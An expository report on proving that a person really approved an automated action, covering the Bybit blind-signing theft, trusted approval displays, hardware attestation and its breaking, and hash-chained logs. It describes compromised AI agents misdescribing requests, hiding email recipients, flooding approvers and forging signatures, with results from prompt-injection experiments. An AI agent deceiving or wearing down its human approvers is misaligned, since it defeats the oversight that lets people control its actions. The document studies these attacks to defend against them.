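A signature looks the same whether or not the operator was coerced. Requiring a second signer in another building makes it harder to threaten everyone at once. Some systems could also offer a duress PIN that appears to work but raises an alarm. An agent can apply milder pressure by sending repeated requests. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, the attacker always got an approval eventually when requests were unlimited, and succeeded in 45 to 60% of trials when they were limited.

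Finally, a machine may operate the key with no person involved. In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, a program stood in for the customer's phone and made valid signatures in thousands of trials. Keeping the key away from any computer the agent controls, and requiring a fresh fingerprint or PIN for each signature, makes this harder. The gateway can also refuse keys unless the device attests that they are stored in approved hardware, which would exclude a program like the one in the experiments.

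## Making the screen show the action that will be carried out

Many signing devices, like the phone's signing function in Agent Step-Up, don't display the data they sign, so a person can produce a valid signature for something other than what the screen described. For example, a drone operator's console could show a truck while sending the operator's card an order that names a bus.

The cryptocurrency industry uses the term "blind signing" for approving a transaction without knowing its full contents. In February 2025, hackers exploited the difference between what the screen showed and the data being signed to steal about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

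### Three valid signatures at Bybit

Bybit kept a large reserve of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a cold wallet, an account for long-term storage. A program on the network controlled the account and acted only on orders that at least three authorised people had signed, as Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The program came from Safe, which publishes free wallet software. According to the wallet vendor Dfns, each signer reviewed the transaction on Safe's website and then connected a Ledger, a small device that holds the signer's key.

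On 21 February, chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives set out to approve a routine transfer from the cold wallet to an account for everyday use. Hackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and altered the website. The site worked normally for everyone else, but when a Bybit executive tried to sign, it sent the Ledger a different order. It then put the original transfer back beside the new signature, so the next signer probably saw the expected transfer too. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou, who signed last, said that all the signers saw the correct destination on Safe's genuine website.

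A Safe wallet holds its money in one part and its rules, including the three-signature rule, in a separate program. The part with the money stores the address of the program it should follow. Instead of making a payment, the order the signers signed ran the hackers' code, which replaced this address with that of the hackers' own program. This let the hackers withdraw everything without Bybit's signatures. They took about 401,000 ether and smaller amounts of related tokens, worth $1.46 billion in total by CertiK's estimate. Weiss's *How North Korea cracked Bybit's crypto safe to steal $1.5 billion* (2025) reports that two minutes later they restored Safe's website to hide their changes to it. Within a week, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

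The signatures were valid because three authorised keys had signed exactly the order that the wallet received. The wallet could not check what Safe's website had displayed. It also did not check who submitted the order, and the hackers submitted it themselves.

This record would support most of the seven claims about a strike. The signatures were made with the right keys before the wallet acted, and it would not have acted without them. Yet no executive had agreed to hand over the wallet, and the signatures don't show this. Tying each signature to one exact action would not have helped, because Safe's wallet already did that and the hackers changed the order before anyone signed it. Requiring three people gave little protection because all three relied on the same website. Two officers who approve a strike on consoles with the same software would have the same weakness.

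### Who was responsible for the screen

On the evening of the theft, Safe announced that its logs showed no unauthorised access. *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}* (2025), a security researcher's analysis, notes that such a statement can be technically true if nobody has detected the malicious change.

Within a week, both companies accepted that the attack had come through the developer's computer. Bybit (2025) stressed that this had allowed the hackers to "totally deceive signers" and that its own systems were intact. Squiffs's *Safe Wallet Found Responsible for ByBit's $1.5 Billion Hack* reported that investigators hired by Bybit had examined the three signers' computers and traced the malicious code to Safe's infrastructure. Safe's wallet team stressed in a statement (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025) that outside researchers had found no flaw in its source code or in the programs that control the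 wallets, and told users to "exercise extreme caution" when signing.

The disagreement was about what the signers should have noticed. CoinDesk's *Bybit and Safe Custody Are at Odds on Who's to Blame* (2025) cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said the theft would have been impossible if Bybit had not signed blindly. Zhou admitted he had not checked the transaction on his Ledger's own screen before signing.

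Checking it would have been harder than this criticism suggests. Rivas and colleagues compared how the real and forged orders would have looked on devices that can display an order's fields. Both consisted largely of long strings of letters and digits. The most important difference was that the forged order had a 1 instead of a 0 in the field for the type of operation, and Bybit had signed a legitimate order with a 1 there in January. The hackers had also named their function "transfer", so the data resembled an ordinary transfer of zero tokens. A device that could not display the fields would have shown the signers even less.

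A stronger criticism of Bybit is that it protected such a large sum with a general-purpose tool. In *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report that ran in the Oman Observer, Charles Guillemet of Ledger, which sells a competing system to companies, said that Safe's product suited hobbyists better than exchanges. Safe replied that some of the industry's largest organisations relied on it. Zhou told the Times, "I should have paid more attention on this area."

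The signatures cannot settle this dispute, since they would be the same whoever was at fault. There was apparently no contract that could settle it either. One of the original developers of Safe's technology told Weiss that the two companies had no formal business relationship, because the software is open source. An organisation that must prove human approval would do better to decide in advance who is responsible for the accuracy of the display.

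### Drawing the display from the action

One remedy is to have trusted code draw the display from the same data that the person signs and the machine acts on. In Agent Step-Up, for example, the gateway writes an approval card from its stored descriptor, and any text from the agent goes into a closed box marked as untrusted.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. A compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outsider and leaves the blind copy out of its description of the email. An approver who reads only that description has no reason to object. The gateway's card lists both addresses in its title and warns that there are two recipients. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. All 15 approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card.

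The card also has to prevent agents from hiding or misrepresenting details of the action. In one test, an agent put 3,000 blank characters before a command that would download and run a program, enough to push the command off a phone's screen. The gateway replaced the blanks with a count and flagged the command. It also keeps field names chosen by the agent in a separate area, so that a label such as "Verified by client" on an attacker's account does not look official.

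Existing approval displays often lack these protections. Kodathala and colleagues tested the approval form in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the approver accepted. Developers can avoid this by following the protocol's specification, which directs sensitive requests to a different mode. AP2's sample approval card shows a name the shop chooses, but the signature covers the shop's ID, so two shops could look the same to the customer.

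A trusted display can show an action accurately only if it can interpret the request. Someone has to define the meaning of every field for every tool, and Agent Step-Up rejects a request with a field it doesn't recognise. Ethereum already has a standard for showing signers readable messages, but Rivas and colleagues point out that it cannot translate an instruction packed inside one of the fields, and the Bybit attack was hidden in such an instruction. They suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that did little except make transfers. Every transaction would then have been readable, but the wallet would have been less flexible.

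Developers disagree about how much more is necessary. In the online discussion *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, one participant argued that the existing standard would "surely have prevented the Bybit hack" if each signer had used a different brand of device and the devices had accepted only approved programs. On this view, more complex schemes would give attackers more to attack. The proposal depends heavily on the list of approved programs, because a signer using any brand of device could still overlook a 1 in place of a 0.

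Printing the order's fields would not be enough for the drone, because few operators could recognise a truck from its coordinates. Trusted code would have to mark the ordered position on the map or video. That takes a larger program, which gives inspectors more to examine. Even then, the display could accurately show an attack based on false information about who is in the truck.

### Checking on a second device

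If malicious software controls the only screen, the person needs a second screen that the software does not control. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends checking each transaction on a separate, secure workstation. This requires extra equipment and time, and it works only if people use it. Bybit's signers already had a second display on the Ledger, which received the forged order.

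The second device also has to examine the data the person is about to sign. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests simulating a transaction before signing it, to preview where the money will go. But if a hacked computer displays a harmless transaction in place of the real one, simulating the displayed transaction will show a harmless result. In the theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024, hackers had taken over several developers' computers, and neither reading the screen nor running simulations revealed the attack, according to CertiK.

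A signer can compare hashes even if the signing device can't decode the order. Trail of Bits proposes that the signer run a script on the separate workstation to compute the transaction's hash, then compare it with the hash on the signing device. The swap at Bybit would have produced two different hashes. However, the signer has to compare all 64 characters every time, because an attacker could search for a forged order whose hash starts with the same few characters. The script also needs the intended transaction from a trustworthy source. If it takes the forged order from a compromised website, the hashes will match.

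Software can make some comparisons automatically. Safe's altered website sent Safe's server the original transfer with a signature for a different order. Rivas and colleagues found that Safe has since added a check that rejects such mismatches. The check would have blocked this attack, but hackers who control the page could get around it by sending the server the forged order and changing only what the signers see.

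Limits on the action can help even when every display fails. Trail of Bits suggests delaying transfers or restricting where the money can go, and disabling the type of operation that the Bybit hackers used. A delay would give an exchange time to notice a theft, but it would also hold up legitimate transfers. It would be useless for a strike order that expires after three minutes.

### What the experiments found

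Kodathala and colleagues measured how much a trusted display helps when an agent misdescribes the action it requests. They used AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks with planted malicious instructions, to form 609 pairs, each combining a user's task with a malicious one. In each pair, the agent described the user's task while requesting the malicious action.

The approvers were simulated. One compared the display with the user's task and noticed every difference, which makes it better at this than any human. Another accepted the agent's description as true whenever the display included it. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

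| Display | Careful approver | Trusting approver |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description only | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Trusted card with the agent's text marked as untrusted | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Trusted card without the agent's text | 0.03 | 0.05 |

For the careful approver, the trusted card cut the attack success rate from 0.54 to 0.03. The attacks that still succeeded used actions that the gateway's policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. The estimates are rough because the 609 pairs drew on only 26 malicious tasks. The 95% intervals run from 0.42 to 0.65 without the card and from 0 to 0.11 with it.

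The card did not protect the trusting approver until Kodathala and colleagues removed the agent's text. A warning label does not help someone who believes the text anyway. Removing the text also has a drawback, because a person may want to know why the agent is asking.

A third simulated approver read only the main fields and sometimes missed a difference. In a separate set of scripted attacks, this approver accepted every forged request when it saw only the agent's description and 10% of them when it saw the trusted card. When the agent described its actions honestly, 20% of attacks succeeded against a display of only the payee and amount, the two details that the European payment rule requires, compared with 6% against the full card. The shorter display never showed an extra recipient on an email, for example.

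Some companies already let a language model approve an agent's actions, so Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 current models from nine vendors. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious. The models caught 30% of the attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the trusted card. They never caught hidden recipients from the description, because it contained no trace of them. The card worked least well when the agent substituted a plausible value, such as an account number with two digits swapped, but the models still caught 88% of those attacks.

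The models refused none of the harmless requests when shown the description and 16% when shown the card. Most of these refusals were due to a flaw in the test materials: the card displayed placeholder text instead of real messages, and the models cited it in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. Still, more detail gives an approver more to object to, and a drone operator who refuses too many valid requests may come under pressure to stop reading them closely. These figures don't measure how often people would catch the attacks, and a model's approval would not satisfy a rule that requires a person's approval.

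The hackers at Bybit controlled the computer's display, which the attacker in these experiments never did. The experiments found no measurable benefit from a phone, but that is not an argument against a second device for a firm in Bybit's position.

### Too many requests

An accurate display doesn't stop an agent from asking again, and Kodathala and colleagues' flooding attacks still succeeded about half the time with request limits in place. In those trials, a compromised agent could send up to 30 different harmful requests in one session to the approver who sometimes missed a difference. Agent Step-Up's default limits allow one open request per session and lock the agent out after three refusals. This still leaves a lot of risk, because an approver who misses one harmful request in five has a 49% chance of missing at least one of three.

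Most developers don't have even these limits by default. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven of the agent runtimes they audited, and none of the seven capped the number of requests. In five runtimes, an agent could open 20 requests in a single turn.

Asking for approval less often might keep people more attentive, but it lets more actions through without approval. Kodathala and colleagues simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each request made the approver more likely to accept the next one. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when every action needed approval and in 62% when none did. Asking only about amounts and new payees lowered the rate to 31%, but most of the successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of these policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so an organisation would need to measure how quickly its own approvers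 tire before choosing one.

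## Proving which device and software produced the approval

A trusted display protects an operator only if the console is running the program that draws it. An attestation report from a chip in the console can provide some evidence of this, but the signature on an approval cannot show it.

### From a key in the chip to a list of approved hashes

Suppose a treaty lets inspectors check the consoles on which operators approve drone strikes. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of attestation, sets out the parts of such a check. For a console, the procedure would have five steps.

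1. Put a key in the chip. The chip maker can generate a private key in the factory and copy it in, but it is safer if the chip generates the key itself and never releases it. The maker then signs a certificate for the matching public key, which vouches that the private key is in a genuine chip.
2. Measure the software as it starts. A small program in read-only memory runs first. It hashes the next program before starting it, that program hashes the operating system, and the operating system hashes the approval program. The console stores each hash where later programs cannot change it, so an altered approval program cannot replace its own hash.
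3. Send a challenge. The inspector's computer picks an unpredictable number and sends it to the console.
4. Sign a report. The chip signs the stored hashes together with the number.
5. Compare. The inspector's computer checks the certificate, the signature and the number, and then compares the hashes with a list of approved values.

The number prevents the console from reusing an old report. Without it, if a technician installed a rogue program in May, the console could keep sending a report from April, when it still ran the approved one. The number shows only that the chip signed the report after the inspector sent the challenge, and the hashes in the report may be older. If the console started on Monday and an attacker took over the running program on Wednesday, a report signed on Thursday could still contain Monday's hashes.

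So far the report describes only the console. The chip can link it to a particular approval by also signing the approval's hash. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) tested this idea with records of an AI agent's actions. The checking program accepted a fresh report that listed the right AI model. It detected a swapped model, an old report and a forged record attached to a genuine report. The experiment used a software imitation of the security chip, so it tested the logic of the check but not the chip's resistance to attack.

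An inspector who arrives months later cannot send a challenge for an approval given at 14:02, so another party or device has to send it at the time. The drone could do this. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for power grids and chemical plants, where equipment accepts commands only from devices that have passed attestation. The drone would fire only if the console's report matched the approved values, and it would keep the report for the inspector. But the drone belongs to the same armed force as the console. A challenge from an international body would be more independent, but few armed forces would accept it because it would alert that body to a strike before it happened. A signed timestamp could replace the challenge, but the protected areas of many processors have no clock of their own.

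### What an attested console adds to a signature

Unlike a signature alone, attestation shows the inspector that the signing key is in a known type of chip and that the console started an approved version of the program. If experts have confirmed that this version displays the order accurately and requires a fingerprint before each signature, the signature is much stronger evidence that a person approved this strike.

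*I-HITL* (2026) makes a stronger case that proof of approval requires attestation. If the only parties are a person, the platform that runs an AI agent and the service that carries out the agent's actions, no protocol can both accept the person's real approvals and rule out forged ones. The person also needs a trusted device outside the agent's control, and the device must attest to the keys it generates so that the agent cannot register a key of its own. Authenticator apps and hardware wallets generally don't meet these requirements. The paper's prototype, Countersign, meets them with a phone app or a Ledger wallet, using the attestation services of Google, Apple and Ledger. The person approves each action with a button press or a biometric check.

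Attestation does not show that the approved program received true information. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Trusted hardware can show that a report of rain came from a particular website, but not that it was raining. Similarly, a console could run the approved program while someone feeds it last week's video of the road.

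A machine could also operate the approved program. If the program requires only a button press, a small motor could press the button, and the attestation report would be the same. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents that sign documents using a key in protected hardware. Once a signing session is open, the hardware cannot distinguish a request the operator wanted from one an attacker planted in a web page the agent read. The paper's design checks each request against a hash the operator committed to in advance, and asks a person whenever there is no such hash. Asking a person helps only if the agent cannot give the person's answer itself.

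The approved program may also do its job badly. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that lets users verify that a particular safety filter checked an online agent's response. They simulated 210 attempts to alter the filter, the attestation report or the response, and the verification detected every one. But one of the filters they used caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test. Because anyone can read the filter's code, a dishonest developer can also search for harmful responses that it will pass. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the proof as proof of safety. The value of an approved hash on a strike console likewise depends on how well the experts examined the program behind it.

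### Whom the inspector has to trust

A matching report is convincing only if several parties have behaved honestly and protected their own systems. Each could make a false report pass.

| Party | How it could make a false report pass |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | Certify a key that is not in a genuine chip, or keep a copy of a chip's key |
| Author of the software | Hide a function that the experts miss |
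| Publisher of the approved values | Add the hash of an altered program to the list |
| Whoever checks the report | Announce a match when the hashes differ |
| Whoever has the machine | Extract the key and sign false reports |

The inspector can compare the hashes directly, without a separate checker. This may be hard to negotiate, because a full report reveals which software versions a device runs, and an attacker could use that to look for known weaknesses. An intermediary could read the full report and pass on only the verdict, but then the inspector would have to trust the intermediary.

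The inspector can also rely less on the publisher if the software's author releases the source code and anyone who compiles it gets an identical program. The inspector can then compute the approved hash independently. Commercial systems often don't meet these conditions. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives the example of the start-up software on Google's protected cloud machines. Google publishes the finished program and signs its hashes, but does not publish the source code. A customer can confirm which version is running but can't see what it does without reverse-engineering the program.

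Trusting the chip maker is especially awkward between rival states. Intel and AMD are American companies, so a Chinese inspector would have to believe that the US government had not obtained the companies' keys. The Ritual employee thinks that both makers almost certainly keep the root keys for the chips they ship, and that a secret legal order could force them to hand over those keys, but calls this speculative. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers supply-chain tampering the most serious threat from states, because one hidden design flaw could affect every chip in a production run.

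### Keys taken from fully updated machines

Device security depends heavily on who has the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed this in *TEE.fail* in October 2025 by attacking servers whose processors have a protected area that even the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read. They needed physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, most of it available second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such an attack at around $170,000.

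Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from fully updated Intel servers with the highest trust status, which let them sign false attestation reports on any computer. They also presented an attestation report from an Nvidia AI chip in another computer as their own, which let them run AI programs without any protection and still pass the check. On AMD servers, they extracted signing keys from software inside the protected area but did not report taking AMD's own attestation key. If a console stored an operator's approval key in that area, whoever took the key could sign approvals elsewhere.

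One of the researchers' targets was BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions and relies on attestation to keep its operators honest. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack took about 15 minutes, and one forged report passed Intel's check even though its software measurements were nonsense.

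Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same position and announced no plans for a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says a software update cannot fix the weakness in current processors, so those processors will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

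The makers' position makes sense for their main customers. A hospital that rents a cloud server mostly fears hackers and other tenants, and the cloud company's guards keep both away from the hardware. Intel (2025) therefore advised anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected.

An inspector can't rely on guards to protect a strike console from tampering, because they may work for the state being inspected. That state can take one of its consoles to a laboratory and spend months trying to break into it. If it extracts the attestation key, it can produce a report for an approval that nobody gave, with the right hashes and a valid signature, and the report will pass every step of the inspector's check. The 2025 experiments covered server processors and not the security chips in phones or Ledgers, so they do not show that a console with similar chips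 would be as easy to break. But an inspector would need evidence that the console could resist its owner, and ordinary attestation does not provide it.

A firm can make its own attestation more credible by running its approval program on a server in the data centre of a cloud company with no stake in the outcome. An employee who wants to forge an approval then cannot simply open the server and tamper with the hardware.

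### Having an organisation vouch for the machine

An attestation report does not normally show where a machine is or who runs it. An Intel server can produce the same kind of report whether it is in a guarded data centre or an attacker's garage. Before the attacks, many cryptocurrency networks accepted any machine with a valid report. According to the Ritual employee, every network that published a response to the attacks either added restrictions on who could run a machine or already had them.

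*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation running a machine vouch for it by signing a certificate for its chip's unique ID. The organisation reads this ID from data that the chip maker has signed. A customer runs the normal attestation check, then confirms that the ID in the organisation's certificate matches the one in the attestation report. A key stolen from a different machine fails this test because the maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. The organisation can cancel its certificate when it sells the machine. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

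Intel has developed a similar scheme for its own chips. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes signed statements that name a machine's owner. The statements last five years by default, which is long for a machine that might change hands, but the profile advises issuers to keep the lifetime short.

Both schemes work when the customer trusts the organisation and fears outsiders. Sakurai explicitly assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the organisation's machines. If the inspected state signs certificates for its own consoles, an inspector learns only that the state has them. Under a treaty, the certificates could still commit the state to a fixed list of consoles. An approval from any other device would then be invalid, and inspectors would know which machines to visit.

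An outside body could issue the certificates instead. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that rely on protected processors, is building a shared register of chips and their locations. According to Sakurai, members may inspect a machine in person and attach radio tags that reveal tampering as part of registration, and each addition needs a majority vote. This suits parties that distrust one another better than TEE Anchor does, but it is much slower. When the Ritual employee surveyed the project, only the in-person inspections were running, and each processor needed a separate one.

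### Seals, enclosures and hardware for treaties

A visit shows where the console is on that day. Since the 2025 attack took about 15 minutes, an owner could carry it out between visits and put everything back. Inspectors would need to seal the case so that opening it left a mark they could find later. An intact seal would support all the attestation reports since the last visit, if the owner could not copy the seal.

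Sealing a console does not help if the owner has already extracted its key. Inspectors should therefore have the machine generate new keys while they watch, then seal it immediately. Some Intel processors have a reset function that gives the machine a new identity and makes certificates for the old one useless.

A tamper-detecting enclosure goes further than a seal by reacting at once. Ansari describes FlexHEG, a design in which a separate processor inside a protected case monitors everything that enters or leaves an AI chip. If someone breaks into the case, the device erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Such an enclosure could protect the key in a strike console, but would not protect against a false video feed. Nobody has yet built FlexHEG and tested it against physical attacks. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they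 expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years.

Other proposals rely on equipment that both sides trust, or on glass boxes, recorders of open design that store only hashes and times.

In an April 2026 taxonomy, Ansari rates how ready such mechanisms are for governing AI chips, based on a personal reading of published work rather than a survey of experts.

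| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Remote attestation based on commercial hardware | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research |
| Remote attestation that resists a state with the machine in its hands | Requires research and development |
| Attesting to the work an AI chip has done | Requires research and development |
| FlexHEG enclosures | Requires research and development |
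| Chips that need several parties' signatures to start a large training run | Speculative |

Ansari assigns remote attestation mainly to agreements between two states, and lists inspections and FlexHEG among the core mechanisms for a multilateral treaty. Ansari expects the most important hardware to take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, roughly six to eight years in total. Inspections are ready sooner, but the most demanding kind, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, is not yet practical.

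These estimates concern chips in data centres. Strike consoles could take less time to replace, because an armed force has far fewer of them than a large data centre has chips, and they do not need the most advanced processors. But they may be harder to protect. Ansari argues that treaty hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break, as long as an attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections. Part of the reasoning is that even a state with an excellent laboratory could not feasibly alter thousands of chips one by one. A state hiding a forbidden training run might have to do that, but a state forging the approval of one strike has to break only one console. If inspectors took apart five consoles out of a hundred, they would have a 5% chance of picking the one that had been tampered with.

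## Keeping a log that cannot be changed unnoticed

An inspector may arrive months after a strike, and until then the inspected party keeps the records. Even if the operator was honest and the console recorded accurately, someone could edit the file before the inspection. The cryptographic solution has four parts, each fixing a weakness in the one before: a chain of hashes, a tree of hashes, a signed summary of the log, and copies of that summary held by outsiders.

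### A chain of hashes

Each link in the chain is the hash of the previous link joined to the new entry. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, uses this rule, here in simpler notation:

L(0) = a string of zeros

L(j) = H(L(j−1) ‖ entry j)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The last link depends on every entry in the log.

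Kao proves that two different logs can end in the same link only if someone finds a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. If two such logs have equal length and the inputs to their shared last link differ, those inputs are a collision. If the inputs are the same, the last entries and the links before them match, and the same reasoning applies one step earlier. Because the logs differ somewhere, walking back must eventually reach a collision, which is infeasible to find if the hash function is sound.

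The proof does not help if no outsider holds a checkpoint, because the owner can change an entry and recompute every later link. A laptop can do this in seconds, even for a million entries. The owner can also delete the last few entries without recomputing anything. Signatures do not prevent either change if the owner holds the signing key. In the email case, the agent's signed log passes every check, but Zhao and colleagues point out that without an outside checkpoint the auditor cannot rule out a rewritten chain.

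*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a time-stamping service designed to stop even a dishonest operator from issuing a false date. A client sends the service the hash of a document. The service returns a signed certificate containing a serial number, the time, the client's ID, the hash and details of the previous request. When the next request arrives, the service sends the first client the ID of the client who made it. To back-date a document to Monday, the service would have to insert it between certificates that other clients have held since Monday. A challenger can ask the clients on either side for their certificates, then ask the clients next to them in the chain. The only remaining fraud is to invent a chain of clients longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

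Publishing a link of the chain in a newspaper makes this fraud much harder, because a forger would have to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world. Surety has used this method since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) shows Haber in 2018 with the current hash in the New York Times.

### A tree of hashes

A chain is slow to check because proving that an entry belongs to it requires every entry that came after. For the first of 1,048,576 entries, the owner has to supply about 34 megabytes, even if each entry is only a 32-byte hash. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta solved this in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992) with a tree of hashes, which Ralph Merkle had earlier used for a directory of public keys.

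To build a Merkle tree, a program hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. For a strike log with four entries, the calculation looks like this:

a = H(0 ‖ order), b = H(0 ‖ approval), c = H(0 ‖ launch), d = H(0 ‖ damage report)

g = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b), h = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d)

root = H(1 ‖ g ‖ h)

To prove that the approval is in the log, the owner gives the inspector the approval and two hashes, a and h. The inspector computes b, then g, then the root, and checks that it matches the known root. The inspector does not need to see the other three entries. The 0 and 1 distinguish entries from pairs, so a forger cannot pass off the pair a and b as an entry.

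Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries, or 2²⁰, therefore needs 20 hashes, which is 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The number of entries doesn't have to be a power of two. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the root M of n entries as

M(n entries) = H(1 ‖ M(first k entries) ‖ M(remaining n − k entries))

where k is the largest power of two smaller than n. The root of a single entry is its own hash, as with a, b, c and d above.

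A second kind of proof, called a consistency proof, shows that the owner has only added to the log. Suppose an inspector holds the root of the four-entry log, and three more entries arrive. The new root is H(1 ‖ old root ‖ M(three new entries)). The owner supplies M(three new entries), which is a single hash, and the inspector checks that it and the old root give the new root. The check fails if the owner has altered any of the first four entries. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

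Laurie and colleagues wrote these rules for public logs of website certificates. Browsers use the certificates to check that they have reached the genuine site. A site's owner can watch the logs for certificates they did not order, although the logs do not stop a company from issuing a false one. The same structure could hold records of any kind, including approvals.

### Two logs for two inspectors

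An owner can still keep two trees and show them to different people. An armed force could show an allied government a log that includes the launch at 14:03 and show an international inspector a log that omits it. Both logs would have valid roots and valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest owner can show different versions of a log to different users, and conclude that users have to trust the log.

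The owner can reduce the need for this trust by regularly signing a summary of the log with the number of entries and the root. If two inspectors compare summaries and find different roots for the same number of entries, the owner's signatures prove the fraud. A-SIT, an Austrian security centre, lists this comparison, known as gossip, as one of the remedies. But inspectors from rival states may not talk to each other, and if they compare summaries months later, both will already have acted on what they saw.

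A better remedy is a witness, an independent organisation that checks each new summary before others rely on it. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network*, a witness verifies that entries are only ever added and guards against split views. A typical exchange has three steps.

1. The owner sends the witness a new summary and a consistency proof.
2. The witness checks the proof against the last summary it signed.
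3. If the new log extends the old one, the witness signs the new summary and keeps a copy.

The specification *tlog cosignature* includes a sample that summarizes a log of 20,852,163 entries in just five lines: the log's name, the number of entries, the root hash, the log's signature and a witness's signature.

A rebuilt log fails this check because it does not extend the summary the witness kept, and a split log fails because an honest witness signs only one version. But if each inspector relies on a separate group of witnesses, the owner can show one version to each group. Requiring signatures from a large majority of all the witnesses prevents this. If there are seven witnesses and every inspector requires five signatures, any two sets of five share at least three witnesses, so the owner would need at least three dishonest witnesses to keep up two versions. The majority requirement doesn't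 help if the owner chose all seven.

Haber and Stornetta proposed using a document's hash to select its witnesses from a large group, so that a forger could not pick accomplices. If half the group were dishonest and the hash were used to select 80 members, a forger would have to try about 2⁸⁰ hashes, or 10²⁴, before finding one that gave only dishonest members. Their method needs many members who can sign at short notice, which would be difficult for a treaty body with a few dozen states.

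Witnesses check only that existing log entries have not been changed or removed. Someone can therefore still record an approval that was never given, and a launch that nobody recorded will be missing from every copy of the log.

Inspectors also need to know whether a log has accepted an entry. In Certificate Transparency, a log can issue a signed timestamp for an entry before adding it, and a dishonest operator might then never add it. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, notes that users of newer logs check a proof of inclusion instead. A drone could be built to fire only after checking such a proof and the witnesses' signatures. The launch would then depend on an approval that could no longer be changed without outsiders noticing, but the check would delay the strike and require a working connection to the log.

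### What a timestamp proves

If witnesses sign a root at 15:00, every record under that root existed by 15:00. Like any hash, the signed root does not show whether a record is true or when the event it describes happened. An officer could write an approval at 14:50 but give its time as 14:02.

The interval between summaries limits what the log can prove about the order of events. With hourly summaries, the approval and the launch at 14:03 would both appear for the first time under the 15:00 root, and the witnesses would have only the owner's word for which came first. Proving that the approval came first requires that someone outside the armed force received the approval's hash before 14:03.

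An inspector may also want to know that a record is not older than it claims, for example to rule out approvals that an operator signed in advance at the start of a shift. A witnessed root can serve the same purpose as the one-time number in Agent Step-Up, and outsiders can check its date. If the operator's signature covers the root that witnesses signed at 14:00, the operator must have signed after that root existed. If a second root, witnessed at 14:05, covers the signature, the operator signed within that five-minute window.

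Timestamps can be useful even if nobody disputes the time. Haber and Stornetta imagined a company that stamps all its documents every day, before anyone knows which will be incriminating. By the time the company learns which ones matter, it is too late to change them unnoticed. For the email firm, a daily summary might be enough. An armed force may learn within minutes that it has hit the wrong vehicle, so its summaries would have to leave its control much more often.

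### Hiding records that someone could guess

Sending only hashes does not keep short, predictable records private, although Haber and Stornetta wrote that it kept documents completely private. Suppose an approval form allows 50 roads, 10 kinds of target, 4 weapons and any minute of the day. That makes 2,880,000 possible approvals a day, and an outsider with a laptop could hash them all within seconds and see which one matches the hash that was sent.

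The remedy is to hash a secret random value together with the record:

stored hash = H(random value ‖ record)

If the value hashed with the record is 256 random bits, an outsider has to guess it as well as the record, which is infeasible. The owner keeps the value with the record and gives both to an inspector entitled to see them. The owner still cannot substitute another record, because that would require finding a different combination of value and record with the same hash, which is a collision.

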